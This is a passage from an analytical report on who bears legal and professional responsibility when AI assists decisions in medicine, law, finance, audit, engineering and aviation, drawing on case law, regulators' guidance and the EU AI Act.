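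A professional can also be negligent by rejecting correct advice, or by not asking for it. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. She may face criticism if her reasons don't withstand logical analysis. Medical Protection says this puts clinicians in a bind, because they risk a claim whether they follow the AI or reject it.

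In principle, the test for negligence is whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it turned out well, so a doctor who overrules the AI for a sound clinical reason can be wrong without being negligent. She may need to prove what her reason was, though, and Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with the answer. Doing this for every trivial question would take too much time away from patients, so the advice makes most sense for decisions that already need an ownership checkpoint.

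A patient who proves negligence must also prove that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. This can be difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have produced had the doctor used it properly. A model that has been updated since the harm occurred may give a different answer. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, therefore advises organisations to record which tools and versions were in use at any time.

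Few decided cases address who is responsible when a joint decision goes wrong. According to NHS Resolution, no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI. In the United States, Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) called the case law sparse after analysing 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software. A Canadian tribunal decided a simpler question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. The case settles little about professional judgement, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for its software.

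### How jurors assign blame

US malpractice law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI was involved, although hospitals may share the risk, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Juries decide many of these cases, so ordinary people's reactions to a disagreement between a doctor and a machine can affect the outcome.

In a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to the podcast Code & Cure, participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found the problem, but the radiologist gained little protection if the AI had missed it too.

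Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would. In England, judges decide negligence claims of this kind, and they may be less susceptible to hindsight. The result still matters because AI systems keep records. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when a physician's final answer was wrong, the AI had been right about half the time. If real mistakes followed the same pattern, many would leave a record showing that the AI had been right.

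A doctor who expects to face such a record has a reason to act on every positive finding from the AI, even when she disagrees with it. That would protect her, but it would lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies and remove the independent judgement that justified having a doctor there. AJMC reports that jurors may be more forgiving when they learn that the AI raises false alarms or misses things. A hospital that measures how often its AI makes these errors can therefore help its patients and also its doctors if they end up in court.

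### The hospital's duty and the maker's

In Britain, the deployer is the most likely target of a claim. In the taskforce's view, an NHS trust using AI for diagnosis keeps a *non-delegable duty* of care, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. Clyde & Co explain that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust also has *vicarious liability* for employees who use AI negligently, which means it pays for their fault even if its managers made no mistake.

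NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against AI makers. Its schemes cover negligence in NHS care, even if an employee used AI without approval, but not the cost of defending a criminal charge of gross negligence. The term "liability sink" is therefore partly misleading for NHS staff, because the money will usually come from public funds. The claim will still focus on the individual's conduct, and she may also face a complaint to her regulator. A doctor in private practice, who has to arrange her own cover, is closer to a literal liability sink.

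Another route is *product liability*. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets a person injured by a defective product claim from its producer without proving negligence, but Parliament wrote the act with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co think a radiology machine with built-in AI might count as a product, whereas a chatbot might not. A patient could still sue a developer for negligence, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. A doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot is therefore probably less likely to share liability with its maker than one who uses a specialised medical device.

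The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the taskforce's position as being that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when acting autonomously. The developer of an agent that adjusts doses itself would therefore face a greater risk of liability than the developer of a system that only suggests them. This ties liability quite closely to control, though a developer could try to avoid the extra risk by adding a human approval step that achieves little.

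Even when a product claim is possible, it can be hard to prove. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a surgical robot displayed error messages during a patient's operation. A US federal court ruled for the robot's maker because the patient had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries.

The European Union has tried to lower this obstacle with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. As Medical Protection explains, the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes producers liable for unsafe updates. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the defect or causal link is at least probable. Producers cannot exclude their liability by contract. Medical Protection wants Britain to adopt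 similar rules.

Product liability law may change, but not soon. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, published the consultation paper *Product liability* on 8 October 2026. Its proposals include restarting the deadline for claims when a producer substantially modifies a product, and extending it to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. Both would help patients whose cancer appears years after an AI system missed the first signs.

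### The UK National Commission

In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an outside group to advise it on new rules. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses from patients, professionals, healthcare providers, companies and others. Respondents largely agreed that no one person or organisation should carry all the accountability (MHRA, 2026).

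Respondents generally agreed that responsibility should be shared, but they disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some chose the professional who used the system, some the organisation that deployed it, and others the manufacturer. One industry organisation proposed dividing responsibility according to "who controls what across the AI lifecycle". Because the respondents volunteered their views, the results do not measure how common each opinion is among doctors or the public.

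The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model that gives manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct responsibilities. The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state which risk controls each side will maintain, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. It also asks the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

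Medical Protection welcomed the commission's warning about liability sinks and its view that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but complained that the commission did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. Medical Protection helps doctors deal with claims, so it has an obvious interest in moving liability to manufacturers, but its complaint has some force. Contracts can divide responsibility fairly only if hospitals can negotiate them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and are less able to prevent harm.

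On the other hand, the Law Commission was already reviewing product liability, so the National Commission could reasonably leave the details to it. A more basic problem is that when people share responsibility for a job, it can go undone. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the biggest risk is "poorly defined responsibility", not sharing itself. For example, a hospital and a supplier might both promise to monitor an AI system, and each assume the other is counting the system's errors.

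### Matching accountability to control

Most of these proposals rest on the principle that people and organisations should answer for a risk to the extent that they could have known about it and done something about it. Under this principle alone, parties could escape responsibility by avoiding knowledge or control. A maker could choose not to test its software on older patients, or a hospital could choose not to count errors, and then plead ignorance. The principle therefore has to include what a party should have found out and the control it should have taken. English negligence law already does some of this by treating poor checks on a tool, or a poor understanding of it, as evidence against the user.

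Compensation also needs separate treatment. An injured patient should not have to wait while a hospital and a software company argue about how much control each had. It makes sense for the hospital to pay first and then recover money from the company, even if the company was mainly at fault.

Medical Protection's second hypothetical case is a good test of the principle. A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and his GP refers him for a chest X-ray to rule out cancer. AI screens the X-ray first and flags nothing, which reassures the radiologist, Dr A. She notices that the root of the right lung looks prominent but attributes this to the aorta and recommends no further scan. Six months later, the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. On review, the original X-ray shows an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

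| Party | What it could have found out | What it could have changed | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | How often the software misses tumours near the root of the lung | The model, its updates and its warnings | A defect, or a known weakness that it did not disclose |
| Hospital | The software's miss rate on the hospital's own past X-rays | The purchase, the contract, staffing and suspension | Buying without a local test, or leaving nobody the time or authority to monitor |
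| Department | Whether radiologists miss more after seeing an all-clear | The reading order, training and audits | A procedure that made false reassurance likely |
| Dr A | What this X-ray showed, and why the GP had requested it | Her reading, and whether to recommend another scan | An abnormality that a competent radiologist would have followed up |

Medical Protection concludes that Dr A and the developer should both be liable. This conclusion leaves out the two parties between them. Somebody decided that radiologists would see the AI's result before reading the X-ray, and it was probably neither Dr A nor the developer.

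Some invented figures show how much that decision could matter. Suppose the software clears 100 of every 1,000 X-rays that show a tumour. Radiologists miss 40 of those 100 tumours if they see the all-clear before reading the X-ray, but only 20 if they read the X-ray first. By changing the order, the department would spare 20 patients a missed diagnosis. The maker would achieve the same by halving the software's misses. If Dr A reads one X-ray in 20 and changes only her own habits, she will spare one patient. She cannot do even that if the viewing software displays the AI's result as soon as she opens the image.

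Dr A's smaller share of control over the whole system does not excuse her reading of this X-ray. She had the image and the history, noticed something unusual, and could have recommended another scan. If any competent radiologist would have recommended one, she should answer for not doing so. But she should not also answer for the reading order, and the department should not be able to treat her mistake as a full explanation of what went wrong.

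A lawsuit could easily produce that result. In England, the man's family would probably sue the hospital trust, and they could win by proving that Dr A was negligent and that an earlier diagnosis would have helped him. Nobody would need to establish whether the reading order had contributed. The family would be compensated, Dr A might get extra training, and her colleagues would keep seeing the all-clear first. The hospital therefore needs its own inquiry into the procedure, whatever happens to the claim.

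### Does stewardship bring control or only blame?

Suppose Dr A had also been the department's AI lead. Under the stewardship model, she would have had a duty to monitor missed tumours and question the reading order. What she learned would increase her legal exposure, because one of the questions NHS Resolution expects in negligence claims is whether anyone disregarded known limitations or concerns about an AI system's performance. A chart in her name showing a rise in misses would be evidence of such a concern.

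Whether this is fair depends on what she could do about the chart. If she could change the reading order or suspend the software, her control would have grown along with her knowledge, and she should answer for how she used that control. If she could only ask a manager to act, she should answer for asking promptly and presenting the evidence clearly. A manager who refused should answer for the refusal, so there must be a written record of the request and the reply. Without data or time, she would be no better off than the ward doctor who was made "AI lead" on top of a full clinic.

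Stewards, too, can be judged unfairly in hindsight. After a death, an ordinary fluctuation on a chart can look like an ignored warning. Even the five colleagues who pooled their audits would wait two months on average for an alarm, so a steward who had received no alarm in the first month would have done nothing wrong. She could show this much more easily if the hospital had approved the alarm limit and the criteria for suspension beforehand.

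The hospital's non-delegable duty also gives the steward some protection, because appointing her does not relieve the hospital of its own liability to patients. Colleagues can still blame her informally, and managers can still open an internal inquiry into her conduct. Before accepting the role, a professional can compare its duties with its powers. If a duty has no matching power, she can ask the hospital to add the power or assign the duty to someone who already has it.

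Even if Dr A refused all such roles, she would still be in the moral crumple zone. She would have to read X-rays in an order someone else had chosen and answer for each one she got wrong. If she were a steward with real authority, she could change the conditions that make those mistakes more likely.

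## What medicine, law, finance, audit, engineering and aviation require

The rules of Dr A's profession partly determine whether she had a duty to question the reading order as well as to read each X-ray carefully. Few professions have written new rules for AI. Most apply rules they wrote for assistants, equipment or statistical models, and these rules differ widely in how much they cover beyond the individual decision.

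### Medicine

On 17 September 2026, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees Britain's health regulators, issued a joint statement with 38 regulators and voluntary registers. *PSA publishes Joint statement of intent on AI regulation* (Professional Standards Authority, 2026) presents it as a commitment to develop shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI. The pharmacy regulator is among the signatories, according to *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations* (Bone, 2026). The principles have not yet been written, so doctors and pharmacists have no new duties for now.

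The delay was deliberate, as the Professional Standards Authority had argued that professional regulators should fit their work into the framework the National Commission was preparing, and that moving ahead of it would be counterproductive. The commission reported a week before the joint statement. *Who is responsible?* (Professional Standards Authority, 2026) describes an earlier meeting, in the spring, where regulators and patients discussed who is accountable when a professional passes on a bad AI recommendation. A summary by the Professional Standards Authority (2026) suggests that guidance should start by helping professionals apply the standards they already have. It adds that some care workers are not covered by any regulator or register, so the public depends on employers' rules and any future law for protection from their mistakes with AI.

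Under *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's code for UK doctors, a doctor must act if inadequate equipment, policies or systems put patients at risk. She should protect the patients, put the matter right if she can, and raise her concern. If Dr A came to believe that the software's all-clear was misleading her colleagues, she would already have a duty to speak up. But that duty begins when she notices a risk, and the code does not require her to look for one by counting missed tumours.

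American rules focus on the individual decision. Under a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, a doctor who uses AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendation. If she follows it, she should be ready to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should document her reasons. Disagreeing therefore takes more work than agreeing, which gives a tired doctor a small but constant incentive to agree.

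The federation's policy therefore treats AI as a tool to be checked. Under guidance from the American Medical Association and voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, the hospital is responsible for governing the system. Some clinicians want a larger role. In February 2026, British organisations for radiographers, radiologists and medical physicists said that expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI in healthcare, and asked for the trained and funded workforce this would need (SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026)).

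In September 2024, in one of the few enforcement actions over AI in hospitals, the Texas attorney general settled with a supplier, Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. It agreed to explain such figures to customers in future and paid no fine. No doctor could have tested the claim from her own work, because she would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be reasonably sure that the rate was that low.

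### Law

American lawyers already have a rule about answering for work they did not do themselves. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with changes. Under Model Rule 5.3, a firm's partners must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that nonlawyers, such as paralegals, act consistently with lawyers' duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a paralegal has a similar duty. The lawyer also answers for the paralegal's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or if she knew of it in time to prevent the harm and did nothing.

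In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to software. In July 2024 the ABA addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to the UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, the opinion discusses the duty of supervision, along with competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour towards courts and reasonable fees.

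State bars have since issued guidance on AI agents. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 covers agents as well as chatbots, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* maintains that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing ones apply in a new setting. Oregon's bar answered "Yes, qualified" when asked whether an agent may talk to prospective clients on a firm's behalf, as NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports. Among other conditions, the lawyer must understand how the agent works and protect confidential information.

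California has gone furthest. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, covers AI agents because the state's supreme court asked it to. Lawyers must understand a system's capabilities, data sources and limits before using it, then review, verify and correct what it produces. The more a system can do by itself, the more oversight they must arrange. They must limit its access to the firm's files, since an agent connected to email and client folders could use one client's confidential information in another client's case. An agent may not file documents or communicate with a court by itself. Lawyers must also reassess these systems periodically, because updates change them, and before using them for new tasks.

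The guidance places the supervision of AI under the duty of competence, so a lawyer practising alone has to supervise her AI even though she has no staff to manage. It applies the rules on supervising people to a firm's staff, who need policies and training. Junior lawyers must refuse to use AI in a way that breaches their own duties, even if a senior lawyer tells them to.

Stewardship includes setting an agent's limits, controlling its access, rechecking it after updates and measuring its errors. The State Bar of California leaves out the last of these and instead expects lawyers to review and approve all outputs. That would be hard to do with one of its own examples of agentic AI, a system that handles client intake, because the agent answers prospective clients before any lawyer has read the conversation. A lawyer can set the agent's limits beforehand and read a sample of conversations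 afterwards, but if she approved every reply, the agent would no longer be doing the intake.

### Invented citations

Most enforcement against lawyers over AI use has concerned citations that an AI system made up. The leading English judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, dates from June 2025 and covers two cases. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. In the other, a client had done legal research with AI, and his solicitor put the research before the court without checking it. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

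The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but decided not to start proceedings. More unusually, they extended responsibility beyond the people who had signed the documents. They wrote that guidance alone had not worked, so heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures. In future cases the court will ask whether they have done so. This is a duty to govern how a whole organisation uses AI, though the judges did not specify what the measures should be.

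A few weeks later, the American federal judge Anna Manasco made a similar distinction in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case in which two filings contained citations invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer had added the citations without checking them, and two others had put their names to the filings without checking either. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines had failed to deter others. She did not sanction their firm, because it had acted reasonably to prevent such mistakes. Since good policies can protect a firm from sanctions even when its lawyers are punished, the firm has a reason to adopt them but less reason to find out whether they work.

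These sanctions have not stopped the problem. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) describes a growing number of sanctions and disciplinary cases. That number may reflect which errors are easy to prove more than which do the most harm. An opposing lawyer can show within a minute that a citation doesn't exist. But if an AI summary omits the one case that would have won the argument, the opponent has no reason to mention it, and the client may never find out.

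At least one legal regulator has examined a whole system before use. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts. The regulator first sought assurance about how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system does not suggest case law, where invented citations are a known risk, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for what it does. The regulator could review the system in advance because a new law firm needs authorisation, whereas an established firm can buy similar software without seeking approval.

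### Finance

In British finance, the main duty rests on the firm, but the Senior Managers Regime also makes a named person responsible for each part of the business. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. She must also take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control.

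The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which share supervision of the largest firms, have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. The chief operations officer usually answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. But if an insurer lets AI decide claims, the head of claims still answers for how customers are treated. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that she could avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT. The head of a hospital's radiology department can more easily say that somebody else is responsible for the software.

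Under the regime, a manager can be fined for trusting a supplier too readily. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved to a new IT system that failed on launch. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The supplier had said it was ready, and he had accepted this without enough checking. The bank had already paid £48.65 million. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a manager who installed an AI claims system because its maker vouched for it.

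In November 2026 the FCA confirmed that these duties also apply when AI agents act. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is aimed at financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), whether the firm builds the system or buys it (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls will contain those risks in normal operation and under stress.

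Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank needs to know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept a payment it orders. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits. All this comes under existing rules, since the FCA does not plan to add regulations for AI.

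What counts as "reasonable steps" for AI remains unclear. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on this by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a hypothetical manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot. She has been warned that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. Outcomes are unchanged in 95 percent of cases, but in the other 5 percent the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that the point is arguable.

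Her position depends on details that the example leaves out. If the pilot study had covered 200 typical customers, about ten of them would have suffered serious failures, and she should have asked about those before approving the tool. If the study recorded no serious failures, its customers were probably unlike the later ones, or nobody checked the outcomes properly. What she did afterwards also matters, because a firm with 24,000 cases a year would harm about 100 customers a month. She would be much easier to defend if she stopped the tool after one month than if she found out about the failures after a year.

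The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, but the lawyer David Rundle complains that they reveal little about what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the coming changes to the regime are not expected to settle the question of reasonable steps. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes the reform bill as mostly moving detail out of legislation and letting regulators write lighter rules.

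The Mills Review, a report to the FCA's board in July 2026, comes closer to stewardship than the current rules do. It describes five human roles, four of which Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) defines briefly. An *operator* asks the AI for help, a *collaborator* plans and acts with it, a *consultant* guides an AI that takes the lead, and an *approver* signs off key steps that the AI has prepared. An *observer* watches results while the AI acts within limits set in advance. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) says that the regime works well when AI supports human decisions, but that greater AI autonomy makes it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control.

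Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) explains that the review would have firms move from testing a model at launch to monitoring it live. The review also questions whether a human in the loop is a safeguard without the right information and the ability to challenge the output. Firms would decide which steps need approval, what the reviewer should see, and how to record a challenge, with more control over actions that are risky or hard to reverse. The review changes no rules, but it gives a commercial reason to settle accountability early. A firm that can't tell who would pay for an agent's mistake will probably require human confirmation at every step and lose much of the benefit.

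### Audit and actuarial work

Auditors must maintain *professional scepticism*, which means having a questioning mind, watching for signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. ISA 220, the international standard on managing an audit, warns about automation bias. The partner in charge must direct and supervise the team and review its work, whatever software the team uses. A companion standard, ISQM 1, requires the firm to choose and maintain suitable technology and to monitor its whole system of quality management. Auditors therefore have duties for both the individual audit and the firm's system, and these are binding in countries that have adopted the standards.

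ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the file to let an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its significant judgements. If an AI tool picks 60 suspicious entries out of two million, listing those 60 is not enough. The file must also explain what the tool was looking for and why the team thought it suitable. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued guidance under which the firm can document once how it tested and approved a tool, and each audit team then documents how it used the tool on its own client.

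The FRC also reviewed how the six largest British firms approve automated tools and found that they generally did not measure the tools' effect on audit quality. Although the firms have a binding duty to monitor quality, they lacked the figures that would show whether human and AI did better together. The hospitals that have an AI committee but no such figures have the same gap.

When an audit fails, both the partner and the firm can face sanctions. After the collapse of Carillion, a large British construction company, the FRC fined the company's auditor, KPMG, £21 million in 2023. It also fined the partner in charge £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. Its findings included serious failures of scepticism. The case did not involve AI, but a partner could face similar sanctions for accepting an AI system's conclusion as uncritically as an optimistic manager's.

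Actuaries, who estimate financial risks for insurers and pension funds, have long relied on models they did not build. ASOP 56, the American standard on modelling, requires an actuary who can't fully examine a supplier's model to disclose how far she relies on it and to make a reasonable attempt to understand its intended purpose, how it generally works, what it is sensitive to, and its main strengths and weaknesses. The standard is more explicit than most other professions' rules that a professional may have to use something she does not fully understand, and must say so if she does.

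In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that accepts or rejects small businesses' insurance applications, or refers them to a person. In tests on invented applications, it did better than simpler uses of a language model, especially when facts were missing or several rules applied at once. For related work on insurers' reserves, they suggest logging the system's outputs, the origin of each assumption and every human override, while the actuary keeps control of the methods. Such a log is especially useful for applications the agent accepts by itself, because a professional who did not see them at the time can check a sample later.

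### Engineering

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts her seal on plans for a bridge or building, and may seal only work done under her *responsible charge*, which the law usually defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this to mean that she must take an active part from conception to completion, and make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. Under this interpretation, reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she wasn't involved in the design.

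Applied to AI, this means that an engineer may not seal a complete design from an AI system after only checking it, however carefully. Medicine and law allow that practice, so a doctor may sign a discharge letter that an AI drafted if she checks it properly. An engineer has to be involved earlier, so that the decisions are hers even if the software does much of the work. She might set the loads, materials and constraints, have the software generate options, choose between them for reasons she can explain, and verify the result with a separate calculation.

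One exception may suit AI-produced designs. When an engineer leaves a project, many states let a successor seal the unfinished plans without redrawing them, provided she can document that she has rethought and reworked the entire design. An engineer who did the same with an AI system's design would have a good claim to responsible charge, but she would save little time.

The NSPE's ethics board applied the principle in a 2024 opinion. An engineer had used AI-assisted software to draft plans for changes to a groundwater site and had checked them only briefly. Some dimensions were wrong, and the plans left out safety features that local rules required. The board did not object to the software, but it concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge.

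Engineers can lose their licences for approving other people's changes without checking them. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods, so each walkway's beams had to support only that walkway. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper beams' connections. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible, and the courts upheld the decision. An engineer reviewing a cheaper connection proposed by an AI system would be in much the same position as they were.

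The engineering rule of responsible charge requires more of a professional in each case than any other rule in this section, but it barely addresses performance across cases. It treats software as a tool, and an engineer can comply on every project without ever learning how often that tool is wrong.

### Aviation

Aviation gives the pilot in command unusually clear authority, but she works within a system that other people govern. US federal rules make her directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and give her final authority over it. In an emergency, she may break other flight rules as far as the situation requires. International rules give pilots in command the same final authority.

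Regulators certify the aircraft before it carries passengers and license the airline and the pilot, so the captain isn't expected to determine whether the autopilot is safe in general. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults. In Europe, airline pilots have a proficiency check about every six months, usually in a simulator, where they practise handling failures they may never meet in flight. These checks resemble the planted errors that a hospital could use to test reviewers, but they are mandatory for airlines.

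The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has sorted AI into levels, so that a system with more autonomy needs more evidence of safety.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a human perceive or analyse | Highlights a runway in fog |
| 1B | Helps a human choose what to do | Ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under human direction | Flies the diversion the captain selected |
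| 2B | Works with a human on a shared goal, and adapts who does what | Proposes a new plan and takes over the radio while the captain flies |
| 3A and 3B | Decides and acts with limited human supervision, or none | Lands the aircraft if the pilots are incapacitated |

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, starting with the assistance and teaming levels. EASA describes the human's authority as full up to level 2A but only partial at teaming level 2B, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives the captain the final word. Either the captain must be able to overrule the AI at any moment, which would make the system closer to level 2A, or the law will have to hold her responsible for less.

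The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving people formal authority over a system without telling them how it works. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor, and the software was not described in the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, and 346 people died. The captains had final authority over their aircraft, but the crew of the first flight did not know the software existed. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet, and the US authority kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and airlines had new training for their pilots. The software was not AI, but the response is the clearest example in these fields of a regulator withdrawing a human–machine system after it failed.

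### The EU AI Act

The professions' own rules will soon overlap with the European Union's AI Act, which applies across sectors. The Act puts its main duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not most software that a private law firm uses to draft documents. The Act largely leaves the requirements for aircraft to aviation law.

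Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer also has to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

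The ward doctor with the title of AI lead lacked "authority and support". Under the Act, a hospital that appointed her to oversee a high-risk system without access to its data or the power to intervene would itself be in breach. But the duty belongs to the organisation, and the Act doesn't require the overseer to be a doctor. Nor does it expressly require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseer catches. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for measuring this, since the Greek teachers who distrusted AI still accepted its harsh marks.

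None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Why the rules differ

| Field | Unit of responsibility | Approval before use | Continuing monitoring | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The doctor for each decision; the hospital for the system | Device regulators approve many products; professional rules add none | Doctors report risks they notice; much hospital monitoring is voluntary | Limits on practice or loss of licence |
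| Law | The lawyer who signs, and those who supervise | None for most software; English regulators authorise firms | Periodic reassessment in California | Costs, reprimand, referral to a regulator, contempt |
| Finance (UK) | The firm and a named senior manager for each area | Regulators approve top managers, but not most AI | The firm must keep its systems under control | Fines and bans for firms and managers |
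| Audit | The partner for each audit; the firm for its quality system | The firm approves its own tools | Required, but firms rarely measure the effect of tools | Fines and exclusion |
| Engineering (US) | The engineer who seals the design | Public authorities often review the plans | Little once the project is complete | Loss of licence |
| Aviation | The captain for the flight; airline and maker for the system | Regulators certify aircraft, airline and pilot | Fault reports, maintenance and repeated pilot checks | Loss of licence or a grounded fleet |
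| EU AI Act (high-risk) | Provider and deployer | The provider must show that the system complies | Both must monitor | Fines for organisations |

The professions' requirements differ partly because some professions make the same kind of decision much more often than others. To be about 95 percent sure that a method fails in fewer than 1 percent of cases, a profession needs roughly 300 cases without a failure. A breast screening programme can examine that many women in a few days, although it will wait much longer to learn the outcomes. An engineer who seals five designs a year would need 60 years. It therefore makes sense for engineering to require close involvement in every design, and for a high-volume service to rely more on counting failures.

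Airline accidents are too rare to show much about whether a new system has made flying safer. If about one flight in a million ends in an accident, even an airline with 1,000 flights a day will have one only every two or three years on average. Aviation therefore collects reports of faults and near misses, which are far more common.

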